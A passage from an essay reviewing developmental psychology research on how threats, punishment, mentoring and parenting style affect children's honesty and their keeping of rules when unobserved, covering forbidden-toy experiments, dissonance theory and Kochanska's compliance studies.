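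More general wording seems to avoid this. Lyon, Malloy and colleagues (2008), in *Coaching, Truth Induction, and Young Maltreated Children’s False Allegations and False Denials*, tested it with 198 maltreated children aged 4 to 7. The interviewer told them they wouldn't get in trouble for talking about something they felt sad or bad about, without saying what it might be. This increased true reports without increasing errors. In a real investigation, though, an interviewer may not be able to offer even this reassurance honestly, because telling can have bad consequences for the child or her family that the interviewer has little control over.

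These experiments also test whether harshly treated children hide more. If a year or so in a harsh school makes small children determined liars, children abused by their parents might be expected to disclose the least. In the experiment by Quas and colleagues, 45% of the maltreated children and 56% of the others told the interviewer about the broken toys before she asked directly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The Effects of Secret Instructions and Yes/no Questions* (Ahern, Stolzenberg and colleagues, 2016), over two-thirds of 262 children kept quiet when simply asked what had happened. The maltreated children disclosed slightly less than the others at two points in the interview, but both differences were of borderline significance.

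Several things could be hiding a larger effect. The maltreated groups included neglected children as well as beaten ones, and some of the comparison children, who came from similar neighborhoods, may also have been harshly disciplined. Ahern and colleagues also mention the possibility that maltreated children trust adults less in general. That would make them less loyal to the stranger who asked them to keep quiet but also less willing to confide in the interviewer, and the two tendencies could cancel out.

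It's also not obvious that fear of punishment kept most of these children silent. When Ahern and colleagues asked them afterwards how they had felt when the toys broke, 70% described a bad feeling and only 9% mentioned consequences, such as not being allowed to play with the toys again. Children may not report fear very accurately, but some of these children probably kept quiet out of embarrassment or because an adult had asked them to.

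### Parents and lying

Punishment at home is harder to study than a threat in a laboratory, so most research compares children whose parents behave differently. Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, gave 196 children aged 9 to 11 a trivia quiz with a prize. The experimenter briefly left during the quiz, giving the children a chance to look up the answers to the hard questions. Children with more rejecting parents were more likely to cheat and to lie about it.

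Rejection is not the same as punishment, and a child's constant lying may lead her parents to reject her, rather than the reverse. Prodan and colleagues also describe the earlier findings as inconsistent. In one study, students who had experienced harsh discipline reported more academic dishonesty, but another found no link between preschoolers' cheating and their parents' behavior. The methods may partly explain the difference, since the students described their parents from memory, while the preschoolers' parents described themselves. A review of 13 studies linked lying to low warmth and poor communication between parents and children.

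One finding they cite, from Stouthamer-Loeber and Loeber, is that there was more deception where parents supervised and disciplined their children little. This goes against the idea that less discipline means less lying. A child whose parents hardly react to anything has less reason to lie, but perhaps also hears less often that lying is wrong.

Findings on family income are also mixed. In the quiz experiment, children from better-off families were more likely to deceive. In a German study reported by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, children from better-off families were more honest, as were children with compassionate parents and children who trusted other people. Income tends to correlate with parents' education and how they discipline their children, among other things, so these comparisons can't show which of them, if any, makes children honest.

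### A year with a mentor

The German study, Abeler, Falk and Kosse's *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (2025), also included an experiment that randomly offered some children a place in a year-long mentoring program. The program, Balu und Du, paired primary-school children with university students, and the children in the study came from poorer families (University of Oxford, *New research reveals mentoring improves children’s honesty years later*). About four years after the program ended, the children who had been offered a mentor were more honest than those who had not. Because the offers were random, differences between their parents are unlikely to explain the result.

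The researchers measured honesty with dice. In tasks of this kind, a child privately rolls a die and reports the result, which determines what she wins. Researchers can't tell whether a particular child lied, but they can estimate how many in a group did by comparing the reports with chance. For example, if only a six won a prize, about 17% of honest children would report one. If 50% reported a six, including everyone who rolled one, then about 40% of the children who rolled something else must have lied.

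Abeler and colleagues' trial tested mentoring rather than punishment. The mentors did not stop parents and teachers from punishing the children as before, so we cannot tell from it whether gentler discipline would have had the same effect. Falsely claiming to have rolled a six to win a prize is also not quite the same as denying a misdeed. But the children rolled in private and could not be caught lying, whether or not they had had a mentor, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain why the mentored children were more honest.

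## Do mild threats keep children from a forbidden toy longer than severe ones?

The mentored children in Abeler and colleagues' trial were more honest even though nobody could catch them lying. In the 1960s, several psychologists argued that a threat could also restrain children when nobody could catch them, as long as the threat was mild.

A child who expects a worse punishment has more reason to obey, but only while the threat lasts. Suppose the girl leaves the biscuits alone because her father would be furious. She knows why she isn't eating one, and can go on liking biscuits as much as before. If he has only said that he would be a little annoyed, and she still leaves them alone, his annoyance hardly explains it, so she may decide that she didn't much want a biscuit. Psychologists call this insufficient justification. When outside pressure is just enough to change what people do, but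 too slight to explain it, they may change their attitudes to match.

The idea comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and try to relieve the discomfort, often by changing one of the thoughts. Its best-known demonstration used rewards instead of threats. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes how Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith gave people a boring task in 1959 and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who got $1, which was too little to justify the lie, were more likely to say afterwards that they had found the task interesting. Those who got $20 had a good enough reason to lie and did not change their opinion.

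### Five toys at the Harvard Preschool

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested the same idea with threats. Their subjects were 11 girls and 11 boys, about four years old, at the Harvard Preschool. The experimenter had spent several weeks playing with the children, so they knew him well when he made the threats.

The experimenter showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank, a fire engine and a set of dishes. He ranked them from first to fifth by holding up two at a time and asking which the child would rather play with. He put the child's second favorite on a table and said he had to leave for a few minutes, and that the child could play with any toy except that one. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry,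 would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, returned, let the child play briefly with everything, and repeated the ranking. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half of them had the mild one first.

No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two reached out and touched it. Anyone watching through the mirror would have thought the two threats equally effective. The children's rankings of the toy told them apart:

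| When the child ranked the toy again | Liked it more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Right after the severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| After the experimenter took the toy away, with no threat (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 45 days after the mild threat (11 children) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 days after the severe threat (11 children) | 3 | 6 | 2 |

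Aronson and Carlsmith suspected that something in the procedure other than the severe threat had made the children in the second row like the toy more. The experimenter had drawn attention to one toy, and the children had then spent ten minutes getting bored with the other four. Several weeks later, the researchers brought half the children back and repeated the session without a threat, and the experimenter took the second-ranked toy with him when he left. Seven of the 11 children (64%) liked it more afterwards, the same share as after the severe threat. So the severe threat probably had little effect of its own on how much the children liked the toy, while the mild threat lowered their liking despite a general tendency for it to rise.

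This control has weaknesses. The experimenter may also have made the toy seem special by carrying it off, and the children had by then heard him forbid a toy twice. A group free to play with all five toys would have given a clearer baseline.

The last two rows matter most for whether the restraint lasts, but they are the weakest part of the result. Each child ranked the toys again at the start of the second session, so Aronson and Carlsmith could compare children who had heard only one of the threats. Five of 11 children liked the toy less after the mild threat, against two of 11 after the severe one. If the two threats had the same effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. Young children's rankings also change from one occasion to the next, and a toy that starts in second place has more room to fall than to rise. Aronson and Carlsmith reported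 a trend that was not statistically significant, and thought it would be ambitious to expect one mild threat to produce a lasting dislike.

Textbooks can make the result sound firmer. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, on opentextbc.ca, describes the drop in liking for the toy, then calls the change long lasting and cites an experiment that Jonathan Freedman published in 1965. But Freedman studied different children and mainly tested whether they would play with the toy.

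### The robot, several weeks later

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Freedman tested what schoolboys of about 7 to 10 would do some time after a threat was removed. The forbidden toy was a battery-powered robot, much more exciting than the other toys in the room. He told all the boys that it was wrong to play with the robot, and told some that he would also be very angry if they did and would have to do something about it. Then he left each boy alone with the toys.

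Several weeks later, a woman who did not mention the earlier session gave the boys a drawing test in a room with the same toys. She told them they could play with anything they liked while she scored their drawings. According to retellings, which disagree on the exact percentages, roughly a third of the boys who had heard the mild threat now played with the robot, compared with two-thirds or three-quarters of those who had heard the severe one.

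Both threats worked about equally well while they were in force. Once they were gone, most of the severely threatened boys went back to the robot, much as Estes's rats went back to the bar when the shocks stopped. In terms of the worked example, the severe threat seems to have raised only the penalty, while the mild one lowered the value of the forbidden act.

Freedman also ran two groups in which the boys heard the same threats but the experimenter stayed in the room, which gave every boy an obvious reason to leave the robot alone. Among these boys, the severity of the threat made little difference to whether they played with the robot weeks later. The mild threat evidently had a lasting advantage only if the boy had a real chance to disobey. A parent who threatens mildly but never leaves the room may therefore gain little over one who threatens severely.

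Freedman retested only the boys who had obeyed the first time, which could have produced a difference by itself. In two hypothetical groups of 20 boys, eight in each badly want the robot. A severe threat stops all 20, and later the eight play with it, which is 40%. A mild threat stops only four of the eight. The other four play with the robot at once and are not retested, leaving 16 boys, of whom four, or 25%, play with it later. The mild threat appears to have worked better even though no boy has changed his mind about the robot. In Freedman's experiment, however, nearly all the boys obeyed under both threats, so this selection cannot explain much of the gap. A bigger problem is that he had only about 20 boys under each threat, so the true difference could be a good deal smaller than the one he found.

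### Cheating in a different game

In 1973, Mark Lepper tested whether the effect of a mild threat extended to children's behavior in other situations. He forbade second-graders to play with an attractive toy, using either a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, a different adult invited them to play a game for prizes. The children kept their own scores and could win a good prize only by falsifying them. Those who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one.

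Of these experiments, Lepper's bears most directly on concealment, because a child who writes down a false score breaks a rule and hides it in the same act. Nobody had threatened the children about cheating, so those in the mild group were not just remembering a gentler warning. The difference between the groups could mean that mild threats made children more honest or that severe ones made them less honest. Either would be a reason to avoid severe threats, but only the first would be a reason to use mild ones.

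Lepper concluded from results like these that adults who want children to adopt a rule as their own should use just enough pressure to get them to follow it. This is often called the minimal sufficiency principle.

One later experiment did not support this. Domanic (1987) told children with an average age of 8 to watch a goldfish and not the television while she left the room for 15 minutes. She gave some a strong threat of punishment and others no threat. A week later, the children came in believing they would rate some toys. She sat them blindfolded with their backs to the toys, took off the blindfold, pretended she had forgotten her questions, and told them not to turn around while she was away for ten minutes. Children who had obeyed without a threat were no better at resisting turning around than those who had obeyed under a strong one.

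Domanic considered her findings inconclusive because of problems with the method. She had 60 children in five conditions, or about 12 in each if evenly divided, and groups that small could easily miss a difference as large as Freedman's. She also tested for a broader effect than Freedman, who looked at whether boys returned to the same robot, while the children in her study faced a new rule about something else. Lepper's children also faced a new temptation, though, so there is one small experiment on each side of the question of whether the effect spreads beyond the original toy.

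### Why would a weaker threat work better?

Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that doesn't involve inner discomfort. In his theory of self-perception, people often work out what they think by looking at what they do, as an outsider would. A child who notices that she hasn't touched a toy, and can't see much that was stopping her, concludes that she doesn't like it very much. If the threat was frightening, she can explain her behavior by the threat and concludes nothing about the toy.

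Both theories predict that children will like the toy less after a mild threat, so the experiments described so far cannot easily distinguish between them. Greenwald (1975) describes a case where their predictions differ. When people are reminded of what they thought beforehand, dissonance theory predicts that they will change their minds more, because the conflict is harder to ignore, whereas self-perception theory predicts that they will change them less, because people look to their own behavior for clues only when their inner feelings are weak or unclear.

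By that standard, Aronson and Carlsmith's result fits dissonance a little better. The children had chosen between the toys only minutes earlier, so their feelings about the second-best one should have been fresh. Mark Zanna, Lepper and Robert Abelson later drew some children's attention to the forbidden toy while they were alone with it. After a mild threat, these children's liking for the toy fell more than the other children's did. But drawing attention to the toy also reminds a child that they aren't playing with it, which is what they need to notice to make Bem's kind of inference. Greenwald doubted that experiments of this sort could decide between dissonance and Bem's account.

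Lepper's result is easier to explain with self-perception, because deciding that she is the sort of person who does as she is told gives a child a reason to be honest in another game, and deciding that a toy is dull does not. Dissonance theory can also explain the result if the child justifies her restraint by deciding that disobedience is wrong rather than that the toy is dull. For parents, whether children change their view of the toy or of themselves matters more than which theory is right. If children only lose interest in the forbidden toy, a parent has to start again with every new temptation, whereas a change in how they see themselves might carry over to acts the parent never mentioned or never finds out about.

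Children may not need much of a self-image to change how much they like something. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) cite earlier experiments in which children and monkeys came to value an option less after rejecting it. These results make it more believable that a four-year-old could persuade herself not to want a toy fire engine, although the experiments involved no threats and the children and monkeys may have liked the rejected option slightly less all along.

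Contrary to both theories, a severe threat might make a toy more attractive by suggesting that it is very good. A child could infer this when an adult says he will leave forever if she touches it. On this view, mild threats have no special power, and severe ones just increase the toy's appeal. The best evidence against this comes from the boys in Freedman's study who had an adult in the room. They heard the same severe threat and should have formed the same high opinion of the robot, yet they played with it about as often as boys who heard the mild threat, also with an adult in the room. Aronson and Carlsmith's comparison with the toy that the experimenter took away is further evidence against it, since the severe threat raised the toy's ranking no more often than removing the toy did.

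The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance gives another reason why strong prohibitions might backfire. He argued that people value being free to choose and want an option more when someone takes it away. Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 test of this idea by Allen and Allen, who asked preschoolers and fourth-graders to rank five toys. They then told each child, without explanation, that they could play with any toy except the one they had ranked third. After about three minutes of questions about siblings and similar topics, they asked for the ranking again. The preschoolers now liked the forbidden toy less, and the fourth-graders liked it more.

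If that difference is real, Aronson and Carlsmith's finding may apply mainly to very young children, and a mild prohibition might make an older child want the toy more. But Freedman's boys were closer in age to the fourth-graders, and most of them left the robot alone after a mild threat. The results may differ because Allen and Allen's children had no opportunity to resist the toy. They spent the three minutes talking to an adult and were never alone within reach of it. A fourth-grader in that position has lost a choice but hasn't done anything she needs to explain to herself. The preschoolers hadn't resisted anything either, though, so neither dissonance nor self-perception explains very well why they came to like the toy less.

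### Small samples and a large replication

The case for mild threats rests on a handful of experiments, mostly from the 1960s and early 1970s, with about 10 to 20 children in each group. Experiments this small detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it, and psychologists at the time were more likely to publish those that found an effect. No large modern study seems to have repeated Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment or Freedman's. Recent work on forbidding things to children can be even smaller. *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children* (Gadaire, McGarry and colleagues, 2023), which compared items that participants could use freely with items they couldn't have, had three participants.

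*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) tested dissonance theory itself on a much larger scale, though with students instead of children. It had almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries. Some students wrote an essay in favor of higher tuition fees after the experimenters reminded them they were free to refuse. Others wrote the same essay because the experimenters told them to. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about something neutral.

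The students who wrote in favor of higher fees came to favor them more, by about one point on a nine-point scale, and they changed more than those who wrote the neutral essay. But the students who could refuse changed no more than those who could not, although dissonance researchers had held for decades that people change their minds only if they feel they had a choice.

This result fits poorly with insufficient justification. Telling someone to write an essay puts more pressure on them than asking does, so the students who were asked should have had more need to justify what they wrote. If the amount of pressure makes no difference to students, it may make none to children. But the difference between asking and telling is small compared with the difference between an annoyed adult and one who says he will never come back. The tasks also differ. A student who writes a page in favor of higher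 fees has to think of reasons, and may persuade herself with them whether or not she had a choice, while a child who stays away from a toy doesn't have to think of any.

Critics of the result include Buttlar and colleagues, who report a reanalysis in which students who felt freer changed their attitudes more, whichever instructions they had received. But students who already had some sympathy for higher fees might both feel freer and change their minds more easily. Other critics suggest that people who click "accept" on cookie banners every day no longer take much notice when offered a choice. That might explain the students' behavior, but it wouldn't show that the older experiments were reliable, so they would still need repeating.

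### How weak is weak enough?

A mild threat has an advantage only if the child obeys it. If the threat is so weak that she plays with the toy anyway, she may have to explain to herself why she broke the rule rather than why she held back, and the easiest explanation is that the toy was worth it or the rule was silly. Judson Mills found something like this in 1958, when he tested schoolchildren's views on cheating before and after a contest in which they could cheat. Those who resisted tended to become stricter about cheating, and those who cheated tended to become more lenient. Domanic arranged for some of her children to break the first rule, and they also tended to break the second one more often, though the difference could have been due to chance.

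Parents therefore have to find a threat that is just strong enough, without knowing in advance how strong that is. Suppose three children need threats of strength 2, 5 and 9 to leave a toy alone. A threat of 5 is just enough for the second child, more than the first needs, and too weak to stop the third from playing with the toy. A threat of 9 stops all three, but the first two can then explain their obedience entirely by the threat. The right strength for one child also depends on how tempting the toy is that day and what else there is to do.

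Aronson and Carlsmith's experimenter worked under easier conditions than most parents face. The children had known him for weeks and presumably didn't want to annoy him. They had four other good toys, and he asked them to leave the fifth alone for only ten minutes. In harder conditions, a stronger punishment may be the only kind that works, and Ross Parke found that intense punishment could keep children away from forbidden toys better than mild punishment did.

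The strength of a threat also matters less if the child has something else to enjoy, as in the animal experiments that Solomon reviewed. If there is fruit on the table, a father may find that a mild "I'd rather you didn't" is enough to keep his daughter from the biscuits, but she still has to be able to reach the tin. If he locks it in a cupboard, she has nothing to resist, like the children in the group where the experimenter took the toy out of the room. Most of those children wanted the toy more when it came back.

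## Why do some toddlers keep a rule when left alone?

The children in the threat experiments obeyed an adult they had known for a few weeks at most. Toddlers learn most of their rules from their parents, who repeat them every day, and some keep those rules when the parent leaves the room. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has filmed several hundred families to find out which toddlers follow rules when alone and why.

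Earlier psychologists disagreed about whether obeying a parent is related to internalizing a rule and keeping it when left alone. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought the two were unrelated. Others saw obedience as the first step toward internalization, and Lepper thought it could help or hinder, depending on how the child explained her obedience to herself. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, argue that these views can be reconciled because toddlers obey in two different ways.

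### Willing and grudging obedience

In committed compliance, a child takes up her parent's request as if it were her own idea, whereas in situational compliance she cooperates only while the parent keeps prompting her. Toddlers want to please their parents but also to decide things for themselves, and Kochanska suggests that a child who wants to do what her mother asks can do both.

Kochanska and her colleagues filmed 108 children with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In the "do" task, the mother asked the child to put away many toys spilled across the floor. In the "don't" task, she told the child not to play with very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach, and enforced the rule during a snack, some play and a period when she was busy.

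Coders scored the video in 30-second segments. A child who went from one pile of toys to the next without prompting, or clapped when the toys were in the basket, showed committed compliance. If she tidied half-heartedly, or began to play whenever her mother stopped reminding her, the coders scored her compliance as situational. Near the shelf, they scored only the times when the child paid attention to the forbidden toys. Looking without reaching, turning away unprompted or saying something like "no touch" counted as committed. Letting go of a toy when told to, then hovering nearby and touching it again, counted as situational.

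Coders who scored the same tape separately agreed fairly well, but they could have agreed and still misread the children's motives. Motives are harder to judge in the shelf task than in the tidying task. A toddler who looks at a toy without touching it may have accepted the rule, or she may be afraid of what her mother will do. Fear is a less likely explanation when a toddler tidies eagerly.

Tidying was also much harder for the children. Near the shelf, committed compliance rose from 40% of the scored segments at 14 months to 85% by 45 months. During tidying, it rose only from 14% to 29%, and situational compliance was about as common. A child can leave a toy alone by finding something else to do, but to tidy a room she has to keep doing something dull.

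### With the mother out of the room

At 33 and 45 months, the mother asked the child to finish the tidying alone and left for five minutes. At every age, she also left the child for eight minutes with the forbidden shelf and a boring sorting job. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute and left.

The table gives the correlations between how children obeyed their mothers and how well they kept the same kinds of rules when alone at the same age. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

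| Conduct when alone | Committed compliance while tidying | Committed compliance near the shelf | Situational compliance (both tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying, 33 months | .39 | .15 | −.06 |
| Tidying, 45 months | .44 | .12 | −.04 |
| Leaving the shelf alone, 33 months | .07 | .34 | .01 |
| Leaving the shelf alone, 45 months | .04 | .38 | −.06 |

Children who obeyed willingly tended to keep the rule when left alone. Situational compliance, or obeying only under pressure, was not significantly related to better conduct alone at any age studied. Children who showed more of it at 14 months were slightly worse at keeping the rule about the shelf at 33 and 45 months.

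These correlations are moderate. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .38 means that about 62 of every 100 children in the top half for willingness near the shelf would also be in the top half when alone, compared with 50 by chance. Seeing a toddler say "no touch" and walk away therefore gives a parent only limited evidence of what the child will do later.

The links were also specific to the task. A child who tidied eagerly was hardly more likely than others to leave the shelf alone. At this age, obedience seems to depend on the kind of rule, so a parent who has taught a child to follow one kind willingly may have to start again with another.

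Willing children behaved better alone even when Kochanska and colleagues held constant how much power their mothers used. Gentle mothering could otherwise have explained the pattern, because mothers who used more power assertion, which here ranged from firm physical handling to threats and slaps, had children who were less willing and who behaved worse when alone. At 45 months, the correlation between a mother's use of power and her child's restraint at the shelf was −.32. The researchers combined each child's scores across the ages and also held the child's sex constant. Children one standard deviation higher in willing tidying still scored 0.37 standard deviations higher when tidying alone. For the shelf, the figure was 0.26, even after the researchers allowed for each child's interest in the toys. Situational compliance at the shelf predicted worse conduct alone.

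In the same analysis, the mother's use of power no longer predicted anything by itself, but this doesn't show that force is harmless. If forceful discipline makes children less willing, and less willing children behave worse alone, comparing only equally willing children would miss this harm.

The tests had other weaknesses. A child told to finish tidying knows that her mother will see the floor when she comes back, whereas a few minutes' play with a forbidden toy may leave no trace. The toy shelf is therefore a better test of whether a child keeps a rule when breaking it could go unnoticed. Children were also tested alone after the sessions with their mothers, so a child who was tidying happily may have carried on. That cannot explain links across time, such as the correlation of .36 between how willingly children obeyed near the shelf with their mothers at 22 months and how well they held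 back alone at 33 months.

### From toddlers to teenagers

An earlier Iowa study found the same pattern in other children. Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig (1995), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, observed 99 children at 26 to 41 months and again at 43 to 56 months. Those who showed more committed compliance as toddlers had internalized their mothers' rules better by preschool age, while situational compliance again did not predict internalization. Toddlers who shared more good moods with their mothers also did better on some of the measures.

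Kochanska (2002), in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, proposed that willing obedience lasts because a child who often obeys willingly comes to see herself as someone who keeps rules, and then behaves accordingly. This resembles Bem's idea that people learn what they are like by watching what they do. Kochanska interviewed 74 children at 56 months about how they saw themselves, and called the result the "moral self". The explanation held only for boys, and only for willingness to obey when told not to do something.

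That is weak support. If about half the children were boys, the result comes from fewer than 40 of them, and in groups this small, chance can easily produce an effect in one sex and not the other. Kochanska also measured the children's view of themselves and their conduct at the same age, so a boy who keeps rules may describe himself as well behaved because he is, without the description influencing what he does.

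In the longest follow-up, *Evidence for Childhood Origins of Conscientiousness* (2019), Kim and Kochanska observed children from another 102 Iowa families at ages four and a half, five and a half and six and a half, for more than three hours in total with each parent. The parents still taking part when the children were 14 rated the children's conscientiousness. The correlation between early committed compliance and later conscientiousness was .19 in the mothers' ratings and .20 in the fathers'. With about 70 teenagers, either correlation could be due to chance.

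The link became statistically significant when Kim and Kochanska combined both parents' scores and adjusted for family income, the child's sex and early self-control. In the mothers' data, it appeared only in children whose self-control at ages 2 and 3 had been low or average. Perhaps children who already have good self-control do not need to be as willing. But the outcome was a parent's opinion of whether a teenager works hard and finishes tasks, which differs from keeping a rule that nobody is enforcing.

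### Fearful and fearless children

The data give some support to the worry that some toddlers who seem willing are actually frightened. Kochanska's team measured fearfulness with tasks such as showing children odd masks or letting them explore a room full of strange objects. Children who were more fearful at 22 months showed more committed compliance near the shelf at that age, with a correlation of .38. For tidying, the correlation was only .11, which could easily be chance. Fear seems to help children hold back, but not to make them more eager to tidy up.

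This is fear of new things in general, not of the mother in particular, and Kochanska thinks it can help a conscience develop because fearful children feel uneasy after doing something wrong. Kochanska and Aksan tested part of this by handing children an object that the experimenter said was precious and that the researchers had rigged to fall apart. Fearful toddlers looked more distressed afterwards, while the children of power-assertive mothers looked less distressed. Solomon's puppies showed that distress after an act need not prevent the next one, but the children who were more upset by the breakage did tend, to some extent, to keep rules better when alone.

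If discipline works by making a child uneasy, the right amount should depend on the child. A quiet "no, we don't touch that" may be enough to unsettle a fearful child, who can then listen to what her mother is telling her. A fearless child may barely notice it. Her mother could raise her voice until the child does notice, but by then the child may be too angry to accept the rule. Any threat strong enough to work on her may also make her resentful.

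Kochanska suggested that a child who trusts her mother and enjoys her company may follow the rules for that reason, whether or not a scolding frightens her. In a follow-up published in 1997, she studied both mothers' gentleness and their relationships with their children, using 103 children she first saw at age 2 or 3. Among the fearful toddlers, those with gentler mothers had a stronger conscience at 4. Gentleness made no such difference for fearless toddlers. They had a stronger conscience at 4 and 5 if they were securely attached to their mothers, meaning that they relied on them for comfort and safety, or if their mothers were responsive.

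Kochanska and Aksan report that the pattern also appeared when researchers measured fearfulness by how strongly a child's skin reacted to emotional images and sounds, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a toddler looks scared. But the evidence comes largely from one research group. Dividing about 100 children into fearful and fearless leaves roughly 50 in each group, and differences between groups that small are often unstable. The benefit of gentle discipline for fearful children had also faded by age 5.

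### Does the willingness come from the parent?

No one assigned these mothers to be gentle, so we can't conclude that gentle, responsive parenting makes children willing and thereby leads them to keep rules on their own. A mother has little reason to use force with a calm, attentive toddler who does as she is asked, but she will carry away a toddler who keeps going back to the shelf. Part of what Kochanska's coders scored as maternal power was therefore a response to misbehavior. Studies of corporal punishment have the same problem.

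Some of the difference between children seems to be there very early. In one study of 92 toddlers, those whose committed compliance stayed low had been described by their mothers at six months as more distractible and less fearful than consistently willing toddlers had. Children are also fairly consistent from one adult to another. In Kim and Kochanska's families, willingness toward the mother and toward the father correlated at .71. Feldman's *Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers* also found that toddlers who were more compliant with one adult tended to be more compliant with the others. If willingness depended only on the particular relationship, it should vary more from adult to adult, although parents who live together may treat a child alike.

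Genes could produce the same pattern. A mother with an even temper may pass it on to her daughter, who then obeys willingly because of her temper rather than how her mother disciplines her. Studies of children living with their biological parents can't separate the effects of genes from those of discipline.

Kochanska and Aksan accounted for how defiant the children were, and power assertion still predicted worse conduct when the mother was away. In another analysis, they found that children who had shared a warm, cooperative relationship with their mothers in the first two years behaved better at about 5, even after accounting for their earlier conduct. These findings make it less likely that the children's own behavior explains everything, but defiance is only one way children differ. Mothers and children probably influence each other, as they seemed to in a Chinese study where toddlers'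 committed compliance and their mothers' encouragement of independence each predicted the other over time.

### Families outside Iowa

The mothers in the 2001 study were volunteers from intact families in eastern Iowa, and 97% of them were White. Chinese families are a useful comparison because their ideas about obedience differ. *Compliance in Chinese and Canadian toddlers* (2003) reports that Chinese 2-year-olds showed more committed compliance than Canadian 2-year-olds and less situational compliance and open protest. Yet Robertson (2026), who observed 219 mothers with children aged 4 to 7, found that Chinese mothers were more power assertive than Canadian mothers.

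These results don't fit easily with the idea that power assertion makes children less willing. But the families and the children's ages differed. Firm commands may also mean something different to a child who sees all the other mothers give them, and coders may not recognize eagerness equally well in both countries.

Another Chinese study followed 95 mothers and children from 14 months to age 5. As in Iowa, toddlers who tidied willingly at 25 months had internalized their mothers' rules better at 5. Among these willing children, those whose mothers had respected their independence did best. But less willing children followed an experimenter's rules better and had fewer behavior problems if their mothers had been more controlling, and they were worse at keeping their mothers' rules if their mothers had left them more freedom. This isn't what we would expect from Kochanska's account of fearless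 children. Low willingness isn't the same as fearlessness, but the result is a reason to doubt that a gentle approach suits every child.

Grudging obedience may also be more of a step towards self-regulation than the Iowa results suggest. *From compliance to self-regulation*, which used data on 1,364 American children, treats situational compliance as a stage before committed compliance and then self-regulation. Both views could be right if situational compliance is normal progress in a very young child but a worse sign in one who still shows it after other children have moved on to committed compliance.

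### Trials that change what parents do

Randomized experiments can control for temperament and genes, because chance decides which parents change their behavior. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 of them. Children obeyed much more when their parents put them in time-out for disobeying, and somewhat more when their parents briefly ignored them. Praise made no clear difference. So mild punishment does increase compliance, at least when someone can see it. But nearly all the experiments took place in a single session, and most measured whether the child obeyed straight away. They can't show whether the children had become more willing to obey or had only learned that disobeying led to time-out.

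Kochanska, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families*, tried to make toddlers more willing to comply. They asked 186 low-income mothers to play with their children every day for about ten weeks. Half learned to let the child lead, without giving orders, teaching or criticizing, and the other half played as usual. The researchers then observed the children near a forbidden shelf. They scored each child by taking the share of segments in which the child showed committed compliance and subtracting the share in which the child disobeyed.

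| Type of play | Before | After the program | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child leads | .55 | .66 | .73 |
| As usual | .48 | .68 | .70 |

Kochanska and colleagues point out that only the child-led play group kept improving after the program ended. But the ordinary play group gained slightly more over the whole period, so the trial gives little reason to think that letting the child lead is better. Both groups improved more than children of similar age in an earlier study, whose families had no program and whose scores hardly changed. Daily play of any kind may therefore help, but the families in the earlier study were mostly better off, and families were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

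A trial with families in more serious difficulty had a clearer result. *Promoting Compliance in Children Referred to Child Protective Services* (2020) followed 101 parents and children. While the children were babies, some parents received a short program called Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, and the rest received a different one. At about age 3, the children in the first group were significantly more compliant. Their parents had become more sensitive to them, which accounted for part of the difference.

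This trial is better evidence than any of the Iowa correlations that parents can influence compliance, since the children's temperaments and genes should have been much the same in both groups. It is less clear which kind of compliance improved. A sensitive parent might raise a more willing child, or might just be better at noticing when the child is about to reach for something and stepping in first. Researchers could test this by running a similar trial and then leaving each child alone with a shelf of forbidden toys, as in Iowa.

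## Does explaining a rule work better than punishing its breach?

When a toddler hits her brother, her parents can send her to her room or tell her that she has hurt him, and many parents do both. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades that the explanation does more than the punishment to make children behave well when nobody is watching. Martin Hoffman, a psychologist at New York University, gave the fullest account of how it might do so.

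### Hoffman's theory

In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) says the moral question is whether someone who could harm another person wants to avoid it, or at least feels guilty afterwards and tries to put things right, even when no one is watching. He traces that motive to "discipline encounters", in which a parent tries to change what a child is doing against the child's will. Among the preschoolers he studied in 1963, parents made two or three attempts in the average encounter, though one took 17, and the children complied in over 80% of encounters.

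That figure doesn't show what the children learned. A girl who gives in on the third attempt may have learned that hitting hurts, or that her mother loses patience on the third attempt. Hoffman's theory is about which of these she learns.

A child first has to listen to the explanation. Suppose she has eaten the last of the biscuits, which her brother was looking forward to. If her father mentions this mildly, she may not take it in. If he shouts, she will focus on him and what he might do next instead of on what he is saying. Hoffman thinks the best amount of pressure is enough to make her stop and listen but not enough to frighten her. The pressure can come from the parent's power or from the child's worry about losing the parent's affection. When a parent uses that worry, for example by refusing to speak to the child, psychologists call it love withdrawal.

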